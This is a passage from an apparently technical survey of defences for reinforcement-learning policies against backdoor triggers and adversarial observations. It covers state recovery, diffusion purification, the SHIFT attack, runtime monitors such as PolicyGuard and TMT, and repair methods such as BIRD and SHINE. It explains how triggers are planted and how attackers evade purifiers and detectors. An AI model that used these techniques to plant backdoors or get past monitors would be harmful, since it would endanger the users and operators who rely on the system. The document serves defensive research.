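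*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) also compares predicted and observed images, but it averages the error over sixteen predicted steps and can calculate it only after those steps have passed. An operator could use this error to notice that something is wrong, but it comes too late to correct the policy's input.

### Later defences that use a model

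Few later backdoor defences use a dynamics model, and those that do tend to use it differently. The closest is Plan2Cleanse, by a different Chen and colleagues. It needs a simulator or another model of the environment. Before deployment, it searches for sequences of an opponent's moves that make the policy fail. During deployment, when the opponent makes a move close to one of these, it simulates several possible actions a short way into the future and takes the one with the highest estimated return.

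Plan2Cleanse thus uses its model to choose a better action rather than to reconstruct what the policy should have observed. It can therefore handle triggers that are real events in the world, which RTS treats as accurate observations. In a contest between two simulated humanoid robots, it raised the backdoored robot's win rate from 35% to 53%. However, it responds only to triggers that its search has found, and the search may miss a rare trigger. RTS requires no prior information about the trigger.

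Two recent defences for robots that follow spoken or written instructions recover a clean input without predicting the next state. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) finds parts of the camera image that receive unusual attention from the policy's network, masks them and reconstructs the image. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small region of the image whose removal returns the network's internal signals to normal. Both methods can work on the first image of an episode, where RTS has nothing to compare, but they require access to the policy's internals and look for triggers that occupy a small part of the image.

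The growing use of world models in robotics could make RTS easier to apply, since users may be able to download a suitable model instead of training one. But *TrojanWorld* (2026) shows that attackers can plant backdoors in world models too, so a downloaded model may need as much checking as the policy it protects.

RTS has received little independent testing. Plan2Cleanse's table of earlier defences and *BehaviorGuard*'s comparison of seven methods both omit it, although both include Bharti and colleagues' projection.

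## Recovery by belief and by generative models

RTS makes a single prediction, which can be badly wrong when several true states fit the evidence. An agent can instead keep a belief, here the set of all true states consistent with its past observations and actions. It can also use a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary observations look like, to turn an altered observation back into an ordinary one. Researchers built these methods to defend against state-perturbation attacks. Sun and Zheng suggest that belief updates could be very useful against backdoors too, but their experiments, like those on the related methods, only test attacks on policies trained without a backdoor. The closest test on backdoors used image classifiers.

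### Choosing the best worst case

Sun and Zheng's agent learns a function Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as usual afterwards. An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest Q in the state it observes. Their agent follows a maximin rule:

π(s̃) = the action a that maximises [ min over s̄ in B_ε(s̃) of Q(s̄, a) ].

For each action, the agent finds the worst value among all states within ε of the observation s̃. It then takes the action whose worst value is highest.

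Pessimistic Q-learning applies this rule during training as well. A simulated attacker, who knows the true state s, shows the agent the observation in B_ε(s) that leads to the worst action. The agent acts on it, receives a reward r and moves to s′. The algorithm then corrects its estimate for the true state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where η is the learning rate and a′ is the action the agent would take under attack in s′. SA-MDP and WocaR choose actions from true states in training but must act on perturbed ones later, and Sun and Zheng blame this mismatch for their unstable results.

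Pessimism has a cost. The observation can lie ε from the true state and the imagined worst state another ε beyond it, so the agent may guard against a state 2ε from the truth. Sun and Zheng prove that, for a simplified version of the algorithm, the loss compared with optimal play without an attack is eventually at most

[(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)²] · 2εγ · (l_r + l_p |S| R_max/(1 − γ)).

Here l_r and l_p limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities change with the state, |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest reward. Even in the easy case of l_r = 1, l_p = 0 and R_max = 1, the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 39,400ε. It falls below 100, the highest possible return, only when ε is less than about 0.0025.

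### Narrowing the belief

The ball around the latest observation takes no account of history. Sun and Zheng therefore replace it with a belief Mₜ, which the agent updates as follows:

1. Begin with every state near the first observation: M₀ = B_ε(s̃₀).
2. After taking action aₜ, list every state that could follow: M′ₜ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, aₜ) > 0 for some s in Mₜ }.
3. When the next observation arrives, keep the listed states that lie within ε of it: Mₜ₊₁ = M′ₜ ∩ B_ε(s̃ₜ₊₁).

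If the attacker stays within ε and the agent knows the transition rule, the true state never drops out of the belief.

In a made-up example on a 5-by-5 grid, the attacker can shift the agent's observed position by one cell in any direction, including diagonally. The agent starts at column 2, row 2, written (2, 2), and moves right twice. A pit is at (4, 1).

| Moves made | True cell | Observed cell | Reachable from the old belief | Within one cell of the observation | New belief |
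|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | – | Columns 2–4, rows 2–4 | The same nine cells |
| 1 | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | Columns 3–5, rows 2–4 | Columns 1–3, rows 1–3 | (3, 2) and (3, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (5, 1) | (4, 2) and (4, 3) | Columns 4–5, rows 1–2 | (4, 2) |

After one move, an agent that considered only the ball could not rule out being at (3, 1), where another step right leads into the pit. An agent that uses the belief can rule out that cell and safely continue. After the second move, it knows exactly where it is, although every observation was false.

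This attacker was careless, because the false positions were inconsistent with one another. Consistent false positions reveal little about the true one. If the attacker had always shown the cell one column to the right and one row up, the belief would still contain nine cells after one move. After two it would contain six, only because the edge of the grid rules out the rest. Sun and Zheng leave open how well an attacker could exploit or manipulate the agent's belief.

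Listing all reachable states is impossible when states are continuous and have many dimensions. Sun and Zheng approximate the list with a particle-filter recurrent network, which keeps 30 weighted guesses, called particles, about the hidden situation. The network updates the guesses and their weights with each new observation and action, giving more weight to guesses that explain the evidence well. A second network turns each particle into a predicted state, and these 30 states serve as the belief. Both networks learn from 30 episodes of random actions under random attacks. The exact update's guarantee no longer holds, because the true state may not be among the 30.

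### Results in a continuous maze

Sun and Zheng tested the belief-based agent, BP-DQN, in a 10-by-10 maze where the state is a pair of coordinates. The agent gained 200 points for finding gold, and lost 50 for reaching a bomb and 1 for each step. The attacker could shift each coordinate by up to 0.5, the length of one step. Such a shift usually gives another valid position, so no single observation looks wrong.

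Under one optimised attack of this size, an ordinary agent averaged −53 points, a smoothness-trained SA-MDP agent −100 and BP-DQN 176. Each half of BP-DQN scored lower alone, with −71 for the maximin rule without the learned belief and 45.7 for an ordinary policy acting on a single recovered state. These scores are averages over ten episodes, and the 45.7 has a standard deviation of 134, so its advantage over the undefended agent is uncertain.

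### Purifying images with a diffusion model

For game screens, Sun and Zheng use the fact that faint noise produces an image the real game never shows, even when a person can hardly see the difference. In Pong, for example, a white bar always has brightness 236 out of 255, but an attack with ε = 15/255 changes its pixels to values between 221 and 251.

A diffusion model learns to remove such irregularities. In training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a clean image over many small steps:

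xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) · xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ · noise,

where βᵢ sets the amount of noise at step i. A network learns to reverse each step. Image generators start from pure noise and run all the reverse steps, while purification starts from the observed screen and runs only a few:

1. Add a little random noise to the observation, so that the attacker's careful pattern becomes harder to distinguish from ordinary noise.
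2. Apply k reverse steps, which move the image towards the screens in the training data.
3. Repeat to obtain four purified screens, and use them as the belief in the maximin rule.

Sun and Zheng call the resulting agent DP-DQN. One version uses a standard diffusion model and in practice adds no noise. The other adds noise and uses a faster model that compresses many reverse steps into one. They trained both models on 30 clean episodes.

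| Agent | Pong, no attack | Pong, ε = 15/255 | Freeway, no attack | Freeway, ε = 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| SA-MDP | 21.0 | −20.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| WocaR | 21.0 | −21.0 | 31.2 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN, standard | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| DP-DQN, fast | 20.8 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 28.9 |

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning produced the attacks in the table. In Freeway, a player guides a chicken across a busy road. WocaR's score of 21.6 is less impressive than it looks because its agent walked forward whatever it observed. DP-DQN lost a little of its score without an attack but kept nearly all of it under one.

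The purifier alone accounts for most of the result in Pong. When Sun and Zheng left the ordinary policy unchanged and gave it one purified screen, it scored 18.8 under the same attack, compared with 19.3 for the full method. The maximin rule without purification scored −21. This is encouraging for someone who cannot retrain a policy, though the result comes from one game and a policy without a backdoor.

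Speed may be a problem. The standard version processed 6.6 frames per second and the fast one 93, compared with 502 for SA-MDP. A robot that must react within a few hundredths of a second could use the fast version but not the standard one.

### Denoisers that use history

Xiong and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and add two networks, a detector and a denoiser. Both are variational autoencoders, which compress their input into a few random variables and then reconstruct it. Both also use a gated recurrent unit as a memory of earlier observations. Sun and Zheng call the design an LSTM-autoencoder, after a similar kind of memory. The detector learns to reconstruct clean sequences. If any number in the latest observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold, the policy receives the denoiser's output instead.

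The denoiser learns from pairs of clean and attacked observations. Xiong and colleagues record clean runs and add the attacks to the recordings afterwards, so the attacks don't make the robot fall during data collection. Against a learned attack, their defence raised the reward of one Hopper policy from 267 to 2,814 and that of a Humanoid policy from 585 to 5,130. Without an attack, the ten defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their reward. Attackers who targeted the defence lowered the defended reward by at most 28%, and some were less effective than attackers who ignored it.

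The Diffusion Model-Based Predictor in *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) removes noise from the current observation using the last action and its own earlier estimates of the state. The policy receives the average of 50 denoised versions. Because the predictor relies on earlier estimates, it risks the same compounding errors as RTS. Yang and Xu reduce them by training the network over several consecutive steps, with its own outputs in place of some true states. Without this change, errors in a Hopper test grew severe as training went on.

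With moderate random noise on Hopper's readings, DMBP raised one policy's score from 25.9 to 85.9, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The policy scored 95.7 without noise. Deliberate attacks were harder to undo. Under one that picked the perturbation with the largest effect on the action, DMBP raised the score from 9.9 to only 38.3. The attacker chose from only 20 random perturbations at each step, so an optimised attack would probably do more damage. In a few tests DMBP lowered the score, in one case from 79.8 to 59.4.

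DMBP can also fill in missing readings. It keeps the known readings fixed and generates the missing ones to match them. With policies and models trained on varied data, Yang and Xu could hide up to five readings from simulated robots with little loss in performance.

### Realistic images with a different meaning

Sun, Zheng and colleagues extend their criticism of the ε-ball to purification, which they argue succeeds because the attacks above are weak. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate its realistic false screens. At each denoising step, it adjusts the image so that the policy chooses an action with a low value in the true state. It then uses an autoencoder to make the image look more like a clean one.

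SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes a detail, such as whether a pedestrian is present. SHIFT-I continues from the false images it has already shown, so the agent observes a consistent but imaginary journey. When Sun and colleagues attacked at every step, the average returns over ten runs were:

| Environment | Ordinary policy, no attack | DP-DQN, SHIFT-O | DP-DQN, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
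|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom (shooting game) | 75.4 | −116.4 | −303.0 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

DP-DQN's score in Pong under attack thus fell from about 19 to the minimum. But the abstract's claim that the attack defeats existing defences is too strong for some settings. When SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the steps, the policy with DMBP still scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in Doom.

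Detection did not help much either. Two standard detectors that track changes between consecutive screens missed both versions of SHIFT in Freeway. A detector for computer-generated images recognised 98% of ordinary diffusion images in Pong but only about 3% to 4% of SHIFT's.

One possible defense is to combine purification with the agent's history, which Sun and Zheng had proposed in 2024 for attacks that change an image's meaning. DMBP already does something similar and often held up better than DP-DQN, though still not well. Sun and colleagues also describe weaknesses in their attack. When SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian, the sudden disappearance does not fit the previous images, so a better detector might catch it. SHIFT-I drifts so far from reality that a single trustworthy observation would expose it. The attacker also needs the policy, its value estimates, the true state at every step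 and about 0.2 seconds to generate each image.

### What carries over to backdoors

A belief set needs a budget ε, which limits how far an observation is assumed to be from the true state. A trigger that exceeds this budget can leave the agent with a small belief set that excludes the true state. In the grid example, suppose that after one move a trigger shows the agent at (5, 5) while it is really at (3, 2). The belief set then contains only (4, 4) and (5, 4), the two cells that are both reachable and within one cell of the observation. A trigger showing (1, 5) would leave the belief set empty, which would at least reveal that something was wrong. If the defender sets ε large enough to cover the whole grid, observations no longer rule anything out, and the belief set contains every cell the agent is predicted to be able to reach.

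The update does not require a ball, though. A defender who knows which readings a trigger can alter could instead keep every reachable state that matches the other readings, as in the lane example. The defender could also discard the vulnerable readings and reconstruct them with DMBP's method for missing readings.

Diffusion purification does not take ε as an input, but its settings still affect how large a change it can remove. Sun and Zheng used 10 reverse steps for small budgets and 30 for the largest, though they found that extra steps did not lower the score in Freeway. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that users of DMBP must also set the number of steps by hand for each size and type of noise.

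The fast version of DP-DQN adds noise in training with a standard deviation of 5/255, far too little to hide a white square on a black background. Enough noise to hide the square would probably also hide the ball. The reverse steps might still remove a square that never occurs in clean screens, but this depends on how the network treats an object unlike the noise it learned to remove.

Tests on image classifiers suggest that diffusion purification may remove only part of a backdoor trigger. *Mask and Restore* (2023) applied DiffPure, a diffusion purifier for small perturbations, to images with backdoor triggers. DiffPure purified the images only partially, and many triggers still worked. A method that located the suspicious region and repainted only that part did much better. Policies might react differently from classifiers, and an agent that meets a trigger repeatedly has more chances to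 make a serious mistake.

A user who cannot retrain a downloaded policy cannot use pessimistic training. Sun and Zheng train an existing policy for another million frames, which for a suspect policy would be an attempt at repair. If the policy came with its Q-values, the user could apply the maximin rule without training, but the attacker may have chosen those values too. Adding the same number to every action's value in one state does not change the best action there, so ordinary tests would not reveal it, but it does change which state looks worst. By subtracting 1,000 from all the values in a state, an attacker could make the agent choose the best action for that state whenever it appeared in the belief.

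The user can still place a denoiser in front of the unchanged policy, but its training determines what it removes. Xiong and colleagues' denoiser was trained to undo particular attacks, and a user who has never seen the trigger cannot add it to the training pairs. Sun and colleagues did know what to include, and they found that DMBP could handle large rotations of the Pong screen once its training included randomly rotated images.

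A diffusion model trained only on clean screens needs no examples of attacks, but nothing in its training leads it to change a screen that already looks clean. Vyas and colleagues' trigger in Breakout is a missing tile, which resembles the gap left when the ball knocks a tile out of the wall. A purifier that put the tile back would probably also restore tiles that the player had really removed. SHIFT has to generate a new false image at each attacked step to mislead a policy that has no backdoor. A backdoor attacker can instead train the policy to respond to an ordinary-looking detail, and then only needs to show that detail.

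## The rival view: detect the backdoor or repair the policy

A trigger may look like an ordinary part of the scene, but a backdoor does no harm until it changes how the policy acts. A defender could therefore leave the observations alone and watch for sudden changes in the policy's behaviour. Another option is to search for the planted behaviour before deployment and train it out of the network.

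Raising an alarm takes less information than recovering a state. To restore a Breakout screen, a defence must supply 7,056 pixel values, including the few that show the ball. An alarm is only a yes or a no, and it can be right even when the trigger hides the ball and makes recovery impossible. When there is no alarm, the policy plays exactly as before. Detection and repair can also handle backdoors that an opponent activates through its moves, which state recovery cannot stop. After a successful repair, the policy needs no further protection from the trigger.

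### Scoring each step

*PolicyGuard* describes an alarm that needs only the states a policy receives and the actions it returns. The defender first records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in a clean environment. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, turns each state-action pair into a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction, then learns to predict the episode's reward from these lists. The alarm uses only the variance, which is small near examples the model has learned from and large far from them.

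In the simplest case, with one stored example at distance d and no noise, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²). A new step at distance 0.1 gets a score of 0.01, and one at distance 2 gets 0.98.

The model takes complete episodes as input, but a useful alarm has to come before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore completes the current episode with endings from recorded clean episodes. It computes the variance of the current step in each completed version and averages the middle half of the results.

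The tests covered patch triggers in three Atari games and triggers made of an opponent's moves in four simulated contests. The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The average was 0.856 for patches and 0.859 for opponents' moves. STRIP, an older method from image classification, scored higher on patches (0.900), but it needs the policy's action probabilities and doesn't apply to the contests.

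PolicyGuard's advantage was clearer against a cruder attack, in which an ordinary program switches from a good policy to a bad one when the trigger appears. STRIP's score fell to 0.482, about the level of chance, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868 when the trigger was a patch and 0.878 when it was an opponent's moves.

False alarms are a practical problem at this level of accuracy. Against the Q-Incept attack in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75.3% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10.1% of clean ones. If one step in a hundred were triggered, 10,000 steps would produce about 75 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 7% of alarms would be correct. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggered steps.

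An attacker who knows about the detector can try to plant bad actions that get normal scores. When the experimenters tried this in two contests, the backdoor worked only after they had poisoned more than 40% of the training data. By then the policy played noticeably worse without the trigger, and its scores under attack had risen well above normal.

### Watching the action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard* starts from the observation that backdoors shift the probabilities a policy gives to its actions. The defender records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each action's probability in clean runs. During deployment, each step gets a drift score,

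½ Σₖ [(pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²,

where pₖ is the current probability of action k.

Suppose a policy has two actions with mean probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and both standard deviations are 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 1. If a trigger makes the policy give the second action a probability of 1, the score is 36. But if the policy rightly gives the first action a probability of 1 in an emergency, the score is 16, because the formula doesn't include the state.

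To avoid reacting to such moments, the defence intervenes only after five consecutive steps exceed a threshold that 5% of clean steps exceed. It then has a 50% chance of replacing the policy's action with the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

In the *BehaviorGuard* tests, the override raised the average score under attack from 33 to 518 in Breakout and from 141 to 1,656 in Seaquest, without lowering scores when the trigger was absent. However, because of the delay, the first four triggered steps always get through. An attacker who used short bursts, like those that ruined the undefended Hopper policy, might never set off the override. The experiments did not include attackers who try to keep the drift low.

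BehaviorGuard can also check a whole policy for a backdoor, assuming that a backdoor leaves traces in the action probabilities even when no trigger is present. This seems to require a baseline from a policy known to be clean, since a baseline recorded from the suspect policy would contain the same traces. A user who has only the suspect policy may not have one.

### Searching for triggers before deployment

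When an opponent's moves trigger a backdoor, defenders can search for it more actively. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues trained an opponent to make the suspect policy fail. The opponent receives a reward of −r whenever the suspect policy receives r. It makes 10 to 40 moves, depending on the game, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender checks whether the suspect policy collapses. The defender repeats the training under different random starting conditions.

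For the hardest backdoors, the search found a trigger from only 11.6% of starting conditions with four-legged robots and 36.6% with humanoid ones. It never succeeded on a clean policy, so a single success was enough to identify a backdoor. If attempts are independent, 60 attempts with an 11.6% success rate have a 99.9% chance of finding a trigger. By repeating the search, Guo and colleagues correctly classified all 50 backdoored and all 50 clean policies in each setting.

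Plan2Cleanse, the defence by Chen and colleagues that simulates possible actions during deployment, replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search. This planning method builds a tree of possible move sequences, simulates them and spends more effort on the branches that look promising. It values an opponent's move a in state s by

Q(s, a) ← −r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the suspect's reward and the maximum covers the next moves that the search has tried. A move therefore gets a high value if it hurts the suspect soon or leads to something that does. When moves are continuous, the search picks some new ones at random and others close to the best move so far.

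Chen and colleagues gave each method up to 1,000 episodes per attempt and measured the share of attempts that found a trigger:

| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robot race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor that rarely activates | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse with the four-legged robots, so some of these triggers are easy to hit by accident. Guo and colleagues also found that the sequences their search found often differed from the real trigger but still worked. This helps the defender, because a sequence that resembles the trigger already does some damage and guides the search towards more damaging ones.

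A backdoor that responds only to one exact sequence would give no such hints. When *PolicyGuard* tested PolicyCleanse on backdoors written as program rules, PolicyCleanse had an AUROC of 0.503.

### Monitoring robots that follow instructions

Some robot policies take camera images and written instructions as input. *TMT* (2026) presents a monitor for these policies that examines activity inside the network. The network first turns its input into tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent parts of the image or the text, and then transforms them layer by layer. The monitor makes two checks, both learned from clean runs:

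- The token check uses a small network that has learned to reproduce the tokens of clean inputs, given the average token from the previous input. A large error suggests a trigger.
- The layer check uses another network that predicts how the tokens will change between two neighbouring layers. A large error suggests that the policy is processing the input in an unusual way.

Either check can raise the alarm. The experimenters trained the monitor on three simulated household tasks and tested it on seven others. A clean run with at least one alarm counts as a false alarm, and the delay is the number of times the robot queries its policy between when the trigger appears and when the alarm is raised.

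| Attack | Detected | False alarms | Mean delay | Detected by the token check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch makes the robot fail its task | 100% | 0.57% | 0 | 100% |
| A box in the scene makes the robot pick up the wrong object | 83.43% | 8.57% | 0.28 | 0.57% |
| A red dot and the word "carefully" make the robot open its gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 | 15.2% |

The detection rates for the second and third attacks depend almost entirely on the layer check, which monitors two layers that must be chosen first. TMT chooses them by analysing a run on a familiar task, one that the token check has flagged as suspicious. The results for new tasks therefore apply to a defender who has already caught one attack. Until then, the defender has only the token check, which would miss nearly all of the attacks that use the box.

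The delay also matters. *TMT* gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife. Each consultation produces several actions, so an alarm nearly six consultations late would probably come after the knife had fallen.

Other detectors did much worse on new tasks. TrustVLA, which also masks suspicious image regions, detected every white patch but only 18% of the attacks with the box, and it raised false alarms in about half of the clean runs. On a real robot arm, TMT detected every attack with no false alarms, but a general detector of unfamiliar inputs did too, which suggests this test was fairly easy.

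### Repairing the policy

The obvious repair, further training in a clean environment, hardly works. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that it raised the average Breakout score with the trigger only from 8 to 10.6, while the same policies scored 298 without the trigger. The policy never encounters the trigger during clean training, so its response to the trigger changes little. A repair method therefore needs at least an approximate copy of the trigger.

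BIRD finds one with the help of the policy's value network, which estimates the future return from each state. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by rewarding the bad action during training, so the value network learns to expect high returns when the trigger is present. BIRD searches for a small, compact change Δ that maximises the average of

Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ))

over the states the policy visits. It then adds Δ to the observations in a clean environment and measures the real reward. If the reward collapses although the value network expects it to rise, the policy probably has a backdoor.

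To remove the backdoor, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to Δ, then retrains the policy with Δ present while keeping its behaviour on clean states close to the original. The reset is needed because Δ seldom matches the real trigger exactly. In one team game, repaired policies won 90.7% of triggered games with the reset and 6.7% without it. In Q\*bert, BIRD raised the average score under attack from 150 to 12,694, compared with 6,180 for projection and a clean score of 13,488.

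However, the value network comes from the same supplier as the policy, and an attacker could provide a clean one. An attacker who edits the finished weights doesn't need to poison the rewards, so the value network may contain no trace of the backdoor.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, instead recover the trigger from attacks that have already succeeded. They argue that most users cannot build a clean environment for a task such as driving. SHINE works with episodes from wherever the agent operates:

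1. A model trained on these episodes identifies the steps that contributed most to each failure.
2. At those steps, the method hides as much of the observation as it can without changing the policy's action. What remains visible is probably the trigger.
3. The defender retrains the policy to perform well when this trigger appears.

In Space Invaders, SHINE raised the average score under attack from 108 to 833. It can work with as few as 20 failed episodes, which matter little in a video game but could mean 20 crashes for a self-driving car. Yuan and colleagues describe SHINE as a "postmortem" defence.

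PolicyCleanse repairs a policy using the triggers it has found. It replaces the policy's bad responses with actions that earn more reward, then trains the policy to imitate a mixture of these corrected episodes and ordinary ones. The repaired policies won at least 3% more often than policies repaired by an earlier fine-tuning method. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but adapting also makes their backdoors weaker and easier to notice.

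*TMT* includes a repair method too, called self-distillation. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy, the teacher, controls the robot using clean observations o. The same actions are also carried out in a second environment that contains the trigger, which produces matching observations õ. A second copy, the student, learns to minimise

‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖².

The first term preserves the policy's ordinary behaviour. The second trains the student to respond to the triggered observation as the teacher responds to the clean one. State recovery has the same aim, but here the student learns this response for one particular trigger.

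Success rates under the three attacks rose from 0–0.4% to 92.2–95.5%, and clean success rates fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. Self-distillation doesn't need a clean policy to learn from, but it does need triggered observations, so the defender must be able to reproduce the trigger. This was possible in the experiments, which used the known triggers, but the user of a downloaded policy normally cannot do it. The monitor might supply recordings of an attack, but to create the matching pairs, the defender would still have to work out which part of the scene was the trigger.

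*BehaviorGuard* compared several of these defences on the same policies. The scores are averages over 1,000 rounds. The times are averages over four single-player games and include preparation and 1,000 episodes of play.

| Defence | Breakout score, no trigger | Breakout score, trigger | Contest win rate, no trigger | Contest win rate, trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 48.7% | 18.3% | 14 minutes |
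| Projection | 212 | 221 | – | – | 2.2 hours |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 44.1% | 43.6% | 1.3 hours |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 48.4% | 47.2% | 6.8 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 51.0% | 47.8% | 35 minutes |

In Breakout, SHINE and BehaviorGuard scored higher with the trigger present than the undefended policy did without it, so these figures reflect more than the removal of a backdoor. SHINE's extra training may have improved the policy in general. BehaviorGuard involves no training, but its fixed sequence of common actions may suit a game that unfolds similarly each time. The Plan2Cleanse team could not reproduce SHINE's results on Atari games, even after several emails with SHINE's first author.

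### What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the defender has reason not to trust the policy's next action, but the agent still has to do something. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm at a workbench, but it may not be for a car in fast traffic or a robot that has to balance.

A backup controller could take over after an alarm, but if it were as good as the policy, the user would have had little reason to download the policy. If it is worse, every false alarm reduces the agent's reward. Suppose the policy earns 1 per step and the backup earns 0.5. With PolicyGuard's false-alarm rate of 10.1% in Pong, the agent would lose about 5% of its reward even without an attack. PolicyGuard would also miss about a quarter of triggered steps, so in a task like Bharti and colleagues' toy process, where one wrong step is enough, the attacker would succeed about a quarter of the time. The *PolicyGuard*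 experiments measured only detection, not how much reward a defended agent would keep.

BehaviorGuard takes its replacement actions from a record of earlier runs, indexed by time step. This is reasonable if episodes unfold similarly, but a robot whose target has moved since those runs may reach for an empty spot.

Plan2Cleanse offers a better answer because its replacement action depends on the current state. In the humanoid race, the defended policy won 53.3% of games, more than the 47.0% won by a policy with no backdoor, so part of the improvement probably comes from planning ahead rather than from removing the backdoor. In the race between four-legged robots, Plan2Cleanse won 31.3% of games, fewer than the 40.3% PolicyCleanse won by repairing the policy.

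The planning also requires computation. Each replacement action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in both races and about 26 milliseconds in the phone network, where looking one step ahead is enough. A defender with a simulator this good could instead use it as the dynamics model in RTS and give the policy a predicted state.

With state recovery, the policy serves as the backup controller, since it can already do the task and needs only a usable input. Detection and recovery can therefore work together, with an alarm triggering the replacement of an observation and a recovery method supplying the new one. RTS already combines the two, but its alarm is a simple distance check that a better detector could replace. Even the *BIRD* paper suggests, as future work, filtering the trigger out of the state before the policy receives it, without any retraining.

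Projection also did better in Chen and colleagues' tests on Atari games than in *BehaviorGuard*'s. In Breakout with the trigger present, the undefended policy scored 16.25, Plan2Cleanse 20.50 and projection 21.46. Without the trigger, projection still scored 21.46, or 94% of the undefended policy's 22.93. It used only 12,000 clean steps, so a shortage of data may not fully explain why projection halved the clean scores in the other comparison. The games differed, though. Scores near 23 suggest much shorter games than scores near 445, with fewer kinds of screen for the safe subspace to cover.

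### What each approach requires

| Method | Access to the network | Data or environment | Retrains the policy? | What happens when a trigger appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | None | Clean states | No | The policy acts on the projected state |
| RTS | Weights or many queries, for the dual-objective model | Clean runs | No | The policy acts on a predicted state |
| PolicyGuard | None | 20,000 clean episodes | No | Alarm only |
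| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Clean runs | No | A common action from clean runs |
| Plan2Cleanse | None | A simulator with rewards | No | An action chosen by planning |
| TMT monitor | Internal activity | Clean runs and one detected attack | No | Alarm only |
| TMT self-distillation | Weights | Matching clean and triggered runs | Yes | The repaired policy acts |
| PolicyCleanse | Weights, for repair only | The game and its rewards | Yes | The repaired policy acts |
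| BIRD | Weights and value network | A clean environment | Yes | The repaired policy acts |
| SHINE | Weights | Failed episodes from real attacks | Yes | The repaired policy acts |

The detector by Vyas and colleagues classifies the activity of a policy's neurons. Like the TMT monitor, it needs access to the network and clean data.

According to the table, a user who can query a policy but not access its internals cannot use any of the four repair methods or the TMT monitor. Of the remaining methods, PolicyGuard needs a backup controller and Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator. Projection and the simpler version of RTS need neither, but they cannot defend against triggers that are real events.

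A user who has the weights and enough computing power can also repair the policy, and BIRD's results suggest that this can work better than projection. But retraining the network would not remove a backdoor written as a rule in the surrounding program. Exact state recovery would still stop such a backdoor if the trigger were a false observation, because the rule would never receive that observation.

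## Whether a trigger can be told apart from an ordinary state

Every recovery method depends on some difference between triggered observations and ordinary ones. Projection works if the trigger lies in directions in which clean states hardly vary, and RTS works if the trigger breaks the environment's usual dynamics. An in-distribution trigger, built from normal-looking elements that almost never occur together, may show neither difference. Some researchers therefore look for unusual behavior in the policy, which may appear even when the trigger looks normal. Recovery is also harder when the trigger is a real object or event, because the observation then contains nothing false.

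### Triggers made of ordinary parts

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) calls a trigger "in-distribution" if the environment itself can produce the observation containing it, and "simple" if it cannot. For example, a grey corner on a game screen is a simple trigger, while a particular combination of the ball's speed, direction and position in Breakout would be in-distribution.

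Their main example is LavaWorld, a grid in which an agent must pass through a gap in a "river" of lava to reach a goal. Each episode also has a line of three extra lava squares. When this line forms a cross or a T with the river, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without such a pattern and went to the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with one.

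In another example, a group of agents must surround a fleeing one, and the trigger is the moment when a pursuer is one step from success. The backdoored pursuer then avoids the last step. Nearly every successful chase passes through such a moment, so this policy would probably fail even without an attack. Ashcraft and Karra give no score for ordinary play. An in-distribution trigger must be rare, or ordinary testing will expose the backdoor.

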